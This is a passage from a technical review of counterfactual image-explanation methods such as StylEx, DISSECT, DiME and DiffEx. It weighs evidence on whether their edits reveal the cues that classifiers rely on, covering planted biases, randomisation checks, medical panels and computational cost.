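Some of the published results show that changing ten coordinates does not automatically flip a decision. Changing up to ten coordinates chosen by label-based ranking flipped only 14.3% of the decisions on perceived gender and 1.0% on cats and dogs. On retinas, even changing AttFind's best ten coordinates in the ordinary generator flipped nothing. But these figures come from generators trained without the classifier, and the paper doesn't say whether the steps were the same size. Random changes might have more effect in StylEx's generator, because its training makes more of its coordinates relevant to the classifier.

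AttFind excludes coordinates that raise the average score in both directions. This gives modest protection against changes that damage the picture, which might raise the score either way. But the rule applies to single coordinates, and ten changes that are harmless individually could together produce an unnatural image.

Another easy check would be to move the selected coordinates in the opposite direction. If a coordinate controls wrinkles and adding them makes the classifier label a face "old", removing them should make it more confident that a young face is young. A set of coordinates would be suspect if moving it in either direction flipped young faces to "old".

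### Can one coordinate carry the whole class?

A more serious objection is that StylEx's generator receives the classifier's output, so each style coordinate $s_i$ includes a term, $b_i \cdot C(x)$, that depends on the predicted class. If $b_i$ is large, $s_i$ will mostly reflect whether the classifier called the original photograph a cat or a dog. The generator could learn to use such a coordinate to control how dog-like the whole animal looks. Changing it would flip the decision very reliably, so it would get the highest score on the sufficiency test. But it would also be the least specific control, because it would alter the ears, eyes and muzzle together, like the single control in progressive exaggeration.

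A coordinate could mostly reflect the class. For example, suppose *C*(*x*) is simplified to one number that is −4 for a typical cat and +4 for a typical dog, and $b_i$ is 0.5. The classifier then contributes −2 to the coordinate for cats and +2 for dogs. If the encoder's part has a standard deviation of 1 and the same average in both groups, and there are as many cats as dogs, the class accounts for 80% of the coordinate's variance. Raising the coordinate by 4 takes it from a typical cat value to a typical dog value.

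A sharp difference between cats and dogs doesn't by itself show that a coordinate controls the whole class, because a coordinate for slit pupils should also differ sharply. It depends on how much of the picture changes with the coordinate. Each style coordinate controls only one feature map, so a single coordinate could control the whole class only if the generator had learned to make that feature map affect many parts of the picture.

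The cat and dog results are good evidence that no single coordinate encoded the whole class. Changing such a coordinate should have flipped the classifier's decision on most images, but changing ten coordinates flipped it on only a quarter of them.

For faces, AttFind's coordinates flipped almost as many decisions with the ordinary generator, which never received the classifier's output. High sufficiency on faces therefore doesn't depend on feeding that output to the generator. In the naming task, people also described specific changes, such as glasses.

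The objection is stronger for the wild cats, leaves and retinas, where training with the classifier made the largest difference. There is also less evidence from people for these classifiers, because the matching task included leaves but not wild cats or retinas, and the naming task included none of the three. The published retina pictures show recognisable signs of disease, which counts against a single all-purpose control. But for each attribute the team showed images on which the change had a significant effect, so the pictures may not be typical.

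A coordinate could encode the class even without the appended output, because the encoder receives the whole photograph and can store in *w* whether it shows a cat. Conditioning the generator on the classifier's output just makes that information easier to use.

Several tests would help, but *Explaining in Style* reports none of them. The simplest is to publish the flip rate after one change, two changes and so on up to ten. A gradual rise would suggest that several coordinates contribute. A rate near 100% after a single change would need a closer look, although one strong cue, such as exudates, could produce it.

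An investigator could also keep the encoder's code for a photograph and replace only the appended classifier output with that of the other class. This shifts each coordinate by $b_i$ times the difference between the two outputs, and the redrawn picture shows everything the generator has tied to the class input. The investigator could then apply those shifts to the top ten coordinates alone. If that reproduced nearly the whole change from healthy to diseased, those ten coordinates would together encode the class. Shifting one coordinate at a time would show whether any of them encodes it alone.

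The most direct test is to retrain the generator with the classifier loss but with the same neutral values in place of *C*(*x*) for every photograph. If the retina score stayed high, *C*(*x*) could not be the reason. If the score dropped sharply, the flips would depend on *C*(*x*), and the investigator would have to check whether the top coordinates had been changing one cue or the whole class.

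## Do the coordinates show the classifier's own cues?

A flipped decision shows that something in the edited picture affected the classifier, but the visible change may not have been responsible. Researchers can test this by planting a shortcut in a classifier's training data and checking whether it appears in the explanation of that classifier.

### A classifier that had only seen men smile

Singla and colleagues ran such a test on progressive exaggeration. They trained two classifiers to recognise smiles in the CelebA photographs. Every smiling face in the first classifier's training set was male, while the second classifier's set had an even mix of men and women. They then edited validation photographs for both classifiers and used a separate gender classifier to count how many faces had changed gender.

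| Direction of the edit | Gender changed, biased classifier | Gender changed, unbiased classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Towards "smiling" | 12% | 7% |
| Towards "not smiling" | 35% | 8% |

The bias shows up clearly when the edits remove a smile and only faintly when they add one. If the biased classifier associates smiling with men, removing smiles should produce more women and adding them should produce more men. When the edits removed a smile, 82% of the faces looked female, compared with 53% for the unbiased classifier. When they added one, only 52% looked male, compared with 48% for the unbiased classifier. Singla and colleagues don't explain the asymmetry. An auditor who looked only at edits that add a smile could easily have missed the bias.

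People detected fewer gender changes than the gender network did. Mechanical Turk workers looked at picture series for 200 faces from each classifier and chose whether "smile" or "smile and gender" was changing. By majority vote, they reported a gender change in 12.5% of the series for the biased classifier and in none for the unbiased one. One of the two possible answers mentioned gender, which was a strong hint. Without it, they would probably have noticed even fewer changes.

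The overall accuracy for this task, 93.75%, is misleading. Singla and colleagues counted "smile" as the correct answer for both classifiers, so workers who never noticed the bias would have scored 100%. They also point out that the bias is much easier to see when the pictures for both classifiers are side by side. Someone checking a real classifier rarely has an unbiased one to compare it with.

Singla and colleagues warn that a GAN trained on biased data will reproduce the bias, but they don't state whether they trained the two classifiers' generators on the same photographs. If one generator was trained on the set in which only men smiled, it could have linked gender to smiling without any influence from the classifier.

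### What DISSECT's designers knew beforehand

Ghandeharioun and colleagues planted cues in three sets of images. They also chose how many concepts DISSECT should look for.

| Images | Planted cues | Concepts requested | Concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured objects | Red object, cyan floor | 2 | Red object; cyan floor |
| Synthetic skin lesions | Surgical markings | 5 | Colour; diameter; asymmetry; border; markings with colour |
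| Celebrity faces | Blond hair, fringe | 2 | Blond hair; fringe |

The coloured objects give the clearest result. A program drew 480,000 scenes by varying six properties, including the colour of the walls and the size of the object. The label depended only on the colours of the object and the floor, and the classifier learned to predict it. DISSECT's two concepts matched these two colours, and changing any other property would have been a mistake.

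For the skin lesions, another program drew more than 2,600 small images. It labelled a lesion as melanoma if the lesion was asymmetrical, had a jagged border, contained several colours or was too large for a square of 40 by 40 pixels. This rule did not use surgical markings, but they appeared more often on melanomas than on benign lesions. A classifier could therefore use the markings as a shortcut, although it did not need them to label the lesions correctly.

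Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude that the markings influenced the classifier because one of the concepts added them. That concept also changed the lesion's colour, which is a real sign of melanoma under the labelling rule. The colour could have changed the classifier's decision, while the markings only helped the disentangler recognise the concept. They could have settled this by drawing the same lesions with and without markings and comparing the classifier's outputs, but they report no such test. Adebayo and colleagues ran this kind of test on the signals they planted.

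The evidence from the faces is stronger. In the biased smile classifier's training data, blond hair or a fringe predicted the label perfectly. DISSECT's edits mainly changed the hair, and about 99% of the edited pictures fell on the intended side of the decision boundary. But both concepts captured the planted biases, so they don't show how much the classifier also relied on the mouth.

In each experiment, the team requested as many concepts as there were cues to find: two for the coloured objects, two for the faces, and five for the lesions (the four real signs plus the markings). The experiments show that DISSECT can separate planted cues under favourable conditions, but not how often it would find an unexpected one.

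None of the seven classifiers in the original StylEx study had a planted shortcut. The study's evidence is recognisable changes and flipped decisions, so the two objections below apply to it more strongly.

### A correlation in the generator's own data

Even if an age classifier relies on wrinkles and ignores hair colour, a generator may learn one control that adds wrinkles and grey hair together, because they often occur together in photographs. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a generator adds grey hair when used to make a young face look old.

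AttFind won't select a coordinate that changes only the hair. But it measures the effect of the whole edit, so when a coordinate changes both the wrinkles and the hair, it can't separate the effect of one from the other.

The problem is harder to spot when the classifier and the generator learn from the same images, as they do in many of these studies. The 2025 framework paper discusses this as a possible source of bias in explanations. For example, if an X-ray edited towards pneumonia gains a metal token, the token may come from either network.

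*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* criticises earlier methods for neglecting these correlations, which can cause unintended changes in the picture. *Looking in the mirror* warns that the generator's encoder may also introduce bias if it comes from outside the classifier and is not aligned with it.

### A pattern that only the classifier detects

An edit might also work through changes too faint for people to see. A classifier's logit depends on every pixel, and many tiny changes can add up. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to pixel value *i*, $\delta_i$ is the change in that value, and no value changes by more than ε, then for small changes:

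$$\Delta l \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i \;\le\; \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 values. Suppose they run from 0 to 1 and the gradients have an average size of 0.005. Changing every value by 1/255, a single brightness level, could then raise the logit by as much as 3.9, enough to take a probability from 0.5 to 0.98 without visibly changing the picture.

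A StylEx coordinate that adds glasses might therefore owe part of its effect to a faint texture.

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) argues that a classifier's output can have small, unrepresentative bumps and dips even among realistic images. A method that looks for the smallest realistic edit may stop at one of these dips and present the resulting edit as an explanation. According to the paper's review, five established methods restrict edits to realistic images but don't protect against this problem.

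*The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (2019) raised this concern before the current image generators existed. It warned that counterfactuals may reflect a classifier's lack of robustness instead of anything in its training data. As a safeguard, it proposed requiring a continuous path from the counterfactual to a real training example.

### Randomising the classifier

*Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) describes a check from research on heatmaps. The investigator replaces the classifier's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and produces the explanation again. This destroys what the classifier has learned, so an explanation that depends on that learning should change. In a companion test, the investigator randomises the training data, for example by shuffling the labels, and retrains the classifier.

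An investigator could test StylEx by running AttFind on the existing generator with a randomised classifier. If the same coordinates ranked highest, the ranking would depend little on what the original classifier had learned. A more thorough test would also retrain the generator with the randomised classifier. If the generator still learned a separate control for retinal exudates, the photographs and the architecture would be enough to explain that control.

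Even a random network may respond to changes that affect many pixels, so hair or glasses might rank highly for both the trained and the random classifier. The test would be more informative for small cues with large effects. If exudates ranked first for the trained classifier and dropped off the list for the random one, that would be good evidence that the ranking reflects what the classifier learned.

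Singla and colleagues write that they used this kind of evaluation to validate progressive exaggeration, but their paper reports no results from a classifier with randomised weights. In a different check, they subtracted the pictures at the two ends of each series to find the pixels that changed most, then replaced those pixels in the original photographs with random values. This reduced the classifier's accuracy more than replacing randomly chosen pixels did, and about as much as replacing pixels chosen using standard heatmaps. The result suggests that the edits highlight regions that matter to the classifier, but it doesn't show which property of those regions matters.

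### Comparing two classifiers

Singla and colleagues' comparison of a biased and an unbiased classifier is more useful for auditing if both generators train on the same photographs. Correlations in the photographs could then affect both explanations, so a consistent difference between the explanations would have to come from the classifiers.

A fuller experiment would explain each classifier twice, with one generator trained on biased photographs, in which only men smile, and another trained on balanced ones. If gender changed for the unbiased classifier when the generator was trained on biased photographs, the photographs alone could produce the apparent cue. If gender changed for the biased classifier even when the generator was trained on balanced photographs, the explanation would be much more convincing.

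One pair of classifiers may not be enough to tell bias from chance. Black, Fredrikson and Wang (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, retrained networks with different starting weights or with one training example left out. Counterfactuals made for one network often failed to get the same prediction from another. Two classifiers trained on the same data could therefore produce different explanations by chance, so an investigator would need several of each kind.

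Black and colleagues found that a counterfactual was more likely to carry over to a retrained classifier when the original classifier was confident about it and its output changed slowly nearby. Larger edits did not reliably help. StylEx users could test its edited pictures on retrained copies of the classifier. If an edit changes the decision of only the original classifier, the cause may be a quirk of that network, but it could also be a shortcut that the copies happened not to learn.

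In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025) trained new classifiers on counterfactual images with the wrong labels. For example, if an edit makes a classifier label a cat as a dog, the new classifier is trained on the edited image with the label "dog". The new classifiers still labelled unedited images accurately, so the edits must have contained useful information about the classes. The new classifiers also relied less on spurious correlations.

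This result suggests that such edits contain useful information. That information may not be visible, because earlier researchers got a similar result with adversarial perturbations. Sadiku and colleagues found that plausible counterfactuals worked better, but a faint pattern could still have supplied part of the information.

### Testing the edited picture itself

An investigator can look for hidden patterns by undoing the visible part of an edit. Suppose a coordinate adds glasses and raises the probability of "old" from 0.30 to 0.60. The investigator pastes the eye region from the unedited picture over the glasses and keeps the rest of the edit. If the probability drops back to about 0.30, the cause was in the eye region. If it drops only to 0.55, most of the effect came from changes elsewhere that people overlooked. This works well for glasses but not for cues such as skin tone, which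 cover most of the face. The pasted edge could also affect the classifier, so the investigator should first paste an identical region into the picture and check that the probability doesn't change.

Another test is whether the new decision survives small changes to the edited input. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026) uses a "non-adversarial rate" for counterfactual graphs, on the premise that most of a counterfactual's close neighbours should also get the new label. For images, one could make 100 copies of an edited face and add different slight noise to each. If 95 copies keep the new label, the cue is fairly robust, but if only 10 do, the edit probably relies on a fragile spot in the classifier.

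Bender and colleagues try to avoid fragile spots from the start. In their method, Smooth Counterfactual Explorer:

1. A second network learns to imitate the classifier, with training techniques that make its output change more smoothly.
2. A diffusion model keeps the edits realistic, while the gradient of the smoother network determines their direction.
3. After each step, the method restores the parts of the image that did not need to change.
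4. The search stops when the original classifier changes its decision.
5. Later searches must make different changes, so that one obvious cue does not hide the others.

Smoothing can hide shortcuts, because a classifier may depend on a fragile cue. For example, the detector of AI-generated images had learned to recognise traces of file processing. Slight noise could erase those traces, and a smoothed copy of the detector might ignore them. The robustness test and the smoother search could then both reject the cue that an auditor needs to find. An edit that fails the robustness test therefore needs another explanation before anyone dismisses it.

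### Does acting on the explanation repair the classifier?

If counterfactual images expose a real shortcut, they should help to remove it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares five ways of correcting classifiers that rely on shortcuts. One of them, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, adds counterfactual images to the training set to weaken the link between the shortcut and the label.

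The task was deliberately hard, with little data and a strong shortcut that was also present in the validation images. Of the five methods, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation improved performance on new data most consistently, and it was the only one that did not need labels showing which training images contained the shortcut. Bender and colleagues similarly report that their counterfactuals helped reduce a classifier's reliance on spurious correlations and raise its accuracy.

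These repairs are some of the best recent evidence that counterfactual images can reveal what a classifier uses, because they lead to an improvement that can be measured independently of the explanation. The evidence is indirect, though, since adding varied images to a small training set might help even if some of the edits showed the wrong cue. And because Bender and colleagues used a diffusion model, their result can't show that StylEx's individual coordinates are faithful.

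These checks are still needed with a better generator. *GRAIL* (2026), which explains classifiers of time series, reports that a more powerful generator can score higher on faithfulness while making the test less meaningful. *GRAIL* therefore also measures how well the generator predicts real observations. The generator's uncertainty estimates were poor on the data where its explanations appeared most faithful. This result may not hold for images, but it is a good reason to test a generator directly instead of inferring its quality from flipped decisions.

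### Radiologists read the edited chests

Atad and colleagues asked radiologists at their university hospital to assess the edits from their chest X-ray version of StylEx. Before seeing the edits, the radiologists listed the main features and possible secondary findings of cardiomegaly, pleural effusion and atelectasis. They then checked for those features in healthy X-rays edited along EigenFind's top three directions.

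Most of the main features appeared in the edits. For every condition, at least one feature appeared with all three directions, so the directions overlap in what they change. Writing the list first was sensible because it kept the radiologists from inventing a medical meaning for whatever they saw.

The disease checklist also limited the findings because it had no place for an unexpected shortcut, such as a hospital label or a change in brightness. Atad and colleagues don't report how many radiologists took part or how often each feature appeared. The study didn't compare the results with those from low-ranked directions. If those directions had produced as many signs of disease, the ranking would have added little.

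Atad and colleagues report that, besides the main disease features, the model had learned to associate chest disease with pacemakers and age. They don't report how often a pacemaker appeared in the edits, so the published X-ray that gained one might be typical or exceptional. A pacemaker is a medically sensible cue but still a shortcut, because a classifier that relied on it could miss an enlarged heart in a patient without one. The team could test for this reliance by erasing pacemakers from real X-rays and by pasting them into healthy ones, which would add a pacemaker as the published edit did.

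### Fifteen cues before an expert panel

The largest medical application is a study by Lang and colleagues at Google, published in *eBioMedicine* in April 2024. They applied StylEx to eight prediction tasks and three kinds of image: photographs of the outside of the eye, photographs of the retina and chest X-rays. Doctors can already recognise a cataract in a photograph, so that task was a check on the method. Doctors don't normally attempt some of the other tasks, such as predicting blood sugar from the outside of an eye.

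The table lists the cues the panel discussed. Each change raised the predicted probability of the outcome in the second column. AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Images | Predicted outcome | AUC | Cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer eye | Cataract | 0.87 | Spokes in the lens; dimmer red reflection from the pupil |
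| Outer eye | High long-term blood sugar | 0.70 | Paler eyelid margin; thinner pale ring around the cornea |
| Outer eye | Low haemoglobin | 0.79 | Less visible blood vessels on the eye; thicker eyeliner |
| Retina | High blood pressure | 0.78 | Narrower arteries |
| Retina | Smoker | 0.71 | Wider veins |
| Retina | Male | 0.94 | More visible vessels in the layer behind the retina |
| Chest X-ray | Any abnormality | 0.97 | Larger left ventricle; wider central chest; change in exposure |
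| Chest X-ray | Black | 0.96 | More conspicuous bones; lower collar bones; smaller upper lungs |

Lang and colleagues write that they chose classifiers with an AUC of roughly 0.8 or more, so that each had learned something worth explaining. But four of the eight were below 0.8, two of them at about 0.7. A cue from one of these four may still be real, but the classifier often ranks patients wrongly.

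To select cues for the panel, the team started with the generator's 5,952 style coordinates. They discarded the first 2,048 because these tended to make coarse and often unrealistic changes. They then moved each remaining coordinate by four standard deviations in both directions and counted the images whose predicted probability changed by more than 0.15. To qualify, a coordinate had to affect roughly 10% of the images in both classes or 20% in one class, and its effects had to be consistent between the classes. The team adjusted the percentages so that about ten coordinates or fewer remained for each task.

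Four standard deviations is a large step. If a coordinate is normally distributed and starts at its average, only about one image in 30,000 would have a higher value than the edited image. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that large changes can make images look unrealistic.

This process left 42 cues, and the panels discussed 15 of them. The panel for chest X-rays had seven members: a radiologist, two machine-learning engineers, two experts on social influences on health, a specialist in human-computer interaction and a scientist with experience across medical fields. The eye panel had two ophthalmologists in place of the radiologist. Clinicians first described each change, using five animated examples. The experts on social influences added their interpretations, and everyone then reviewed the notes and the research literature before meeting to discuss them.

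**The known cues.** The panel recognised both signs of cataract, as well as the narrowed arteries, the widened veins and the less visible blood vessels on the eye. It also recognised the enlarged left ventricle and the wider central chest, which can result from an enlarged aorta. The classifiers for smoking and blood pressure had no labels for the blood vessels, so these matches show that StylEx can bring out signs that nobody supplied. But like the signs of disease in the original StylEx study, they are weaker evidence about what the classifier itself relies on.

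Exposure is the clearest example of a likely confounder in the chest X-rays. The panel suggested that sicker patients more often have their X-rays taken in bed with portable equipment, which gives more variable exposure. But the paper contradicts itself on the direction of the effect. Its abstract links abnormality to underexposed images, while its results link it to overexposed, darker ones.

The height of the collar bones may also reflect how the X-ray was taken, since they tend to sit higher in portable images. Higher collar bones lowered the predicted probability that a patient was Black. The panel had expected the opposite, because Black patients have higher hospitalisation rates, but in this collection portable-style views made up 76% of the images of White patients and 69% of those of Black patients, which fits the classifier's behaviour. The panel also regarded lung volume as a probable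 confounder. It did not attribute the difference in bones to biology, because living conditions and other unmeasured factors could affect bone density.

The pale ring around the cornea also gave a surprising result. The ring becomes more common with age, as does high blood sugar, but a thicker ring lowered the predicted probability of high blood sugar. The photographs came from a screening programme that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained may have been unusually healthy. Plots of blood sugar and diabetic eye disease against age supported this explanation. The classifier could therefore have learned the pattern from the photographs, but so could the generator, which trained on the same ones.

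Lang and colleagues suggest that the pale eyelid margin could reflect disease of the eyelids' oil glands, which is more common in people with diabetes. They also present the retinal differences between men and women as previously unknown. The finding about vessel visibility conflicts with earlier research, and the panel suggested that differences in short-sightedness or pigmentation within the collection might explain it. These expert interpretations, like that of the embryo texture found by DISCOVER, still need separate measurements.

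The team trained most of the classifiers to predict age and sex as well, so that they could check for confounding, and this is how they connected eyeliner with sex. An auditor using this method would have to train a new classifier with several outputs, which might use different cues from the one already in service. The outputs also share most of their network, so a change in both the sex and haemoglobin predictions doesn't prove that the classifier uses sex as a step towards predicting low haemoglobin.

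Lang and colleagues describe their results as hypotheses and say the method was not designed to establish causes. The panel proposed useful follow-up tests, such as analysing seated and standing X-rays separately. A more direct test of the eyeliner cue would be to photograph the same people with and without eyeliner and compare the classifier's predictions, without using the generator.

The selection of the 15 cues also makes StylEx look easier to interpret than it is. One expert in each field chose them for visible clarity, lack of repetition and physiological plausibility. These criteria could exclude a strange shortcut as implausible and would exclude a hidden pattern as unclear. The supplementary files describe the full set, but the paper doesn't report how many cues changed the prediction without obviously changing the image.

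## Is a new generator for every classifier worth its cost?

StylEx needs a new generator for each classifier. Google told van de Geijn and colleagues that training one took about a week on eight GPUs, or about 1,344 GPU-hours. If all seven generators in the original study took that long, training them would have taken more than a year on a single GPU. Searching a finished generator is much faster, taking 12 hours with AttFind or five minutes with EigenFind in Atad and colleagues' experiments.

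Checking an explanation by retraining the generator from a different random start takes another week, and so does checking it by retraining with a randomised classifier. An updated classifier may also need a new generator, because the existing generator learned to preserve whatever the old classifier responded to.

### Rebuilding StylEx without the training code

Google's training code depended on internal software, so the company could not release it. Van de Geijn and colleagues wrote their own training program and tried it on 32-by-32-pixel images of handwritten digits. A run of 50,000 steps took nine hours on one older processor. Google's models trained for 250,000 steps on images with 64 times as many pixels.

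Training was unstable even on digits, and only the scheme without random codes converged. The team's own settings may have contributed. Their learning rate was five times Google's, and they used a Wasserstein GAN loss, whereas StyleGAN2 normally uses a logistic loss. Their experience shows that StylEx is hard to reproduce from the published description, but it is weaker evidence that the method is unstable.

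The run that converged used the classifier that labeled every digit an eight, so the paper's central claim about training went untested. A proper test needed three models: StylEx, StylEx without the classifier, and a plain StyleGAN2. Training all three would have taken at least 24 hours, even for digits. The team concluded that using StylEx in many domains is possible but seems impractical. However, Atad and colleagues trained three working generators for chest X-rays, so the training is feasible for other research groups.

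### One autoencoder for many classifiers

The earliest cheap alternative appeared in the same year as StylEx. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, trained an ordinary autoencoder on four collections of chest X-rays, without any classifier. To explain a decision, their method encodes the X-ray as *z* and computes how the classifier's output *f* would respond to a small change in each latent number. It then moves *z* in that direction and decodes the result:

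$$z_\lambda = z + \lambda\,\frac{\partial f(D(z))}{\partial z} \qquad x'_\lambda = D(z_\lambda)$$

*D* is the decoder, and λ sets the size of the step. A series of steps gives a short animation. The same autoencoder worked for three existing classifiers, which also made them easier to compare, because any difference between their explanations must come from the classifiers. With StylEx, which trains a generator for each classifier, a difference could also come from the generators.

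The method has no separate control for each cue, so if the classifier responds to both heart size and lung density, the step changes both, much as progressive exaggeration does. It also can't show anything the decoder can't draw, and the results depend heavily on the size of the latent code. With a large code, the changes to the heart were spotty and hard to read. A smaller code seemed to control the heart's size, but if it was too small, the ribs disappeared.

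Cohen and colleagues ran the randomisation test that StylEx still lacks. As they randomised the weights in the classifier's layers, their maps of the changed pixels diverged from the originals faster than three kinds of heatmap did. This is good evidence that the explanations depended on what the classifier had learned.

The explanations were less useful for catching mistakes. Two radiologists reviewed 240 positive predictions, half of them wrong, once with heatmaps and once with the animations. The animations raised their confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 on a five-point scale. Confidence in wrong predictions should have fallen but rose by 0.04, a change too small to be significant. One radiologist did suspect that the classifier was using a shortcut, recognising pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) by the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it.

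### Naming the cue first

*Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023) uses a ready-made StyleGAN2, and the user types in the attributes to test, such as "bangs" or "lipstick". CLIP, which can match images with text, helps find the style coordinates that produce each attribute. The system then changes one attribute at a time, within limits, to move the classifier's output as far as it can. The attribute's sensitivity score is the average change in that output over many images.

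The method needs no retraining for a new classifier or attribute. It also passed a test with planted biases. In one case, nearly all the young people in an age classifier's training set had bangs and almost none of the older people did. The method gave bangs the highest score of any attribute.

The method is good for checking a list of suspected cues, but someone has to think of typing each one, such as "bangs", and a cue that isn't on the list stays hidden. The smaller scores also need to be interpreted with care. For the same biased classifier, a generator trained with attribute labels gave a similar result for bangs but lower scores for the other attributes, possibly because its controls were better separated.

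Researchers still use StyleGAN in this way. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) describes Detect, which changes individual features in StyleGAN's latent space and sorts those that affect a classifier into relevant and spurious ones. Detect found weaknesses in classifiers that had scored well in ordinary tests.

### Steering a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. It makes a new image by starting with random noise and cleaning it up in many small steps.

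Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, used this process to edit photographs. Their method, DiME, adds a moderate amount of noise to a photograph and then removes it step by step. At each step, the classifier's gradient nudges the picture towards the target class:

$$z_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(z_t) - \Sigma(z_t)\,\nabla L,\; \Sigma(z_t)\big)$$

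Here $z_t$ is the noisy picture, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance that the diffusion model predicts for the next, slightly cleaner one. The loss *L* rises when the classifier gives the target class a low probability or the picture differs too much from the original. Most classifiers were trained only on clean images, so at every step DiME fully denoises a copy of the picture and gives that to the classifier. With 60 steps, a single edit takes roughly 1,800 passes through the diffusion model.

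The pictures were far more realistic than those from progressive exaggeration. FID was 3.17 versus 35.8 for smiles, and 4.15 versus 53.4 for age. Part of this difference probably comes from starting with a lightly noised photograph, which keeps much of the original.

Realistic edits weren't always meaningful, though. Bender and colleagues later ran DiME on a hair-colour classifier and tested the successful edits on a second network trained to imitate that classifier. Only about 20% also changed the second network's decision. The edits were often faint and low in contrast, so many probably exploited quirks of the first classifier.

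According to *FiRe* (2026), a later method called FastDiME speeds up this approach by estimating the clean picture in one step instead of completing the whole process. This saves a lot of computation, but errors in the estimate can make the classifier's gradients unstable.

### DiffEx against StylEx

None of these methods produces a ranked list of cues without either a user's suggestions or further work. Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, get the suggestions from a language model. Their method, DiffEx, trains nothing:

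1. GPT-4 looks at sample images and lists attributes in a hierarchy, from broad categories such as facial hair down to particular beard styles.
2. An editing tool uses Stable Diffusion XL, a public text-to-image model, to apply each broad attribute to sample photographs.
3. The classifier scores the edited photographs, and DiffEx keeps the attributes with the highest average scores.
4. It tries the subtypes of those attributes and keeps the ones that score higher than the broader attribute.

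DiffEx found that adding a collar made a classifier much more likely to label an animal a dog. The collar is a clear shortcut, and the user didn't have to suggest it. DiffEx also works on whole scenes. Adding a tractor made one classifier more likely to label a place rural. StylEx's published examples all show single subjects, such as a face or a leaf.

Kazimi and colleagues also compared DiffEx with StylEx directly. They showed edited pictures of birds to 35 people and asked which of four attributes had changed. The average scores were 88.4% for DiffEx, 76.5% for StylEx and 53% for Grad-CAM, where guessing would average 25%.

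This result is weak evidence about which method explains a classifier better, because people in the DiffEx condition saw the name of the attribute next to the picture, while those in the StylEx condition saw only the picture. It is also unclear whether StylEx made the pictures in its condition. Five of the eight attributes, including beak shape and throat colour, are missing from Kazimi and colleagues' own list of what StylEx had found for birds. The study's description suggests that the "StylEx" condition may have shown DiffEx's edits without their labels, in which case the 12-point gap measures how much a label helps.

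The comparison of attribute lists has similar problems. DiffEx lists ten attributes for retinas and StylEx lists four, but the classifiers were different, and some of DiffEx's extra attributes had little effect. Adding "cataract" changed the retina classifier's score by an average of only 0.04. Four of the ten leaf attributes changed the leaf classifier's score by 0.10 or less.

DiffEx saves people the work of naming each control, which StylEx requires. But it can find only cues that GPT-4 lists and Stable Diffusion can draw. It may also miss a specific cue within a broad category, because it tries subtypes only when the category itself scores well. Fifty people rated how well the edits changed only the intended attribute, and the averages were 3.2 out of 5 for both birds and faces. They didn't rate the retinal images, so the study doesn't show whether a general-purpose image generator draws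 a macular hole correctly.

### Directions that work on many images

Other methods look for edits that apply to a whole collection of images and so are closer to StylEx's style coordinates. These methods use a diffusion autoencoder, in which an encoder summarises an image in a latent code and a diffusion model redraws the image from that code.

Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, found directions in a generator's latent code that flip a classifier's decisions across a dataset. The search needs only one image and the classifier's outputs. *DifCluE* (2025) groups the latent codes within each class into clusters, such as different kinds of smiling face, and uses a linear classifier to find a direction for each cluster. It needs class labels, not concept names. But the clusters describe variation in the images, so an auditor would still have to check which directions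 affect the decisions of the classifier under study.

Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues (2025) went back to training a generator for each classifier. Their method is also called *DiffEx*, but it is separate from Kazimi and colleagues' method. Like StylEx, it uses the classifier's score as both an input and a loss, but it replaces the GAN with a diffusion autoencoder. They then trained small networks to find directions that change the image in different ways, and ranked these directions with a procedure much like AttFind.

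The researchers were mainly interested in microscope images of cells, where a drug's effect can be hard to see. One drug scatters the Golgi apparatus, a structure that processes proteins inside the cell. Moving along the top direction scattered the Golgi or gathered it together, depending on which way they moved. Measurements of real cells confirmed that the drug scatters it. The other directions all made the same change, so the method found the cue but not a set of distinct controls.

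Sobieski and Biecek's method found no explanation on either cell dataset. Bourou and colleagues suspect it failed because a search based on one image doesn't work when the images vary widely. It may instead have failed because its generator wasn't trained on the classifier, which would be strong support for such training. Bourou and colleagues didn't run their own method without the classifier, which would have separated the two possible causes.

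### What the fastest methods leave to the user

The newest methods need much less computation to make each picture. *CounterFlow* reports needing substantially less than GAN or diffusion methods. Bender and colleagues measured several methods on one processor, using a hair-colour classifier that relied on gender as a shortcut. They also added each method's pictures to the training data and measured the "gain", the share of the remaining error that retraining removed. They calculated the gain from average accuracy across the four combinations of hair colour and gender.

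| Method | Pictures per second | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| DiME | 0.02 | 16.0% |
| Smooth Counterfactual Explorer | 0.02 | 23.4% |
| FastDiME | 1.5 | 13.1% |
| Diffusion autoencoder with one direction | 15.6 | 5.0% |
| Bender and colleagues' dictionary method | 14.3 | 35.5% |

At these speeds, DiME takes about 14 hours to make 1,000 pictures, while the dictionary method takes 70 seconds. AttFind needs nearly 2.9 million pictures for 250 images, and DiME would take more than four years to make that many. A method that slow is practical for explaining individual decisions, but not for trying thousands of controls one by one.

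The dictionary method had a large advantage in this test because its dictionary contained two directions built from labels for blond hair and gender, which effectively gave away the shortcut. On tissue slides, where the dictionary used no such labels, the method's gain was 35.0%, compared with 22.2% for the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, but the dictionary method's results varied widely between runs. The benchmark didn't include StylEx.

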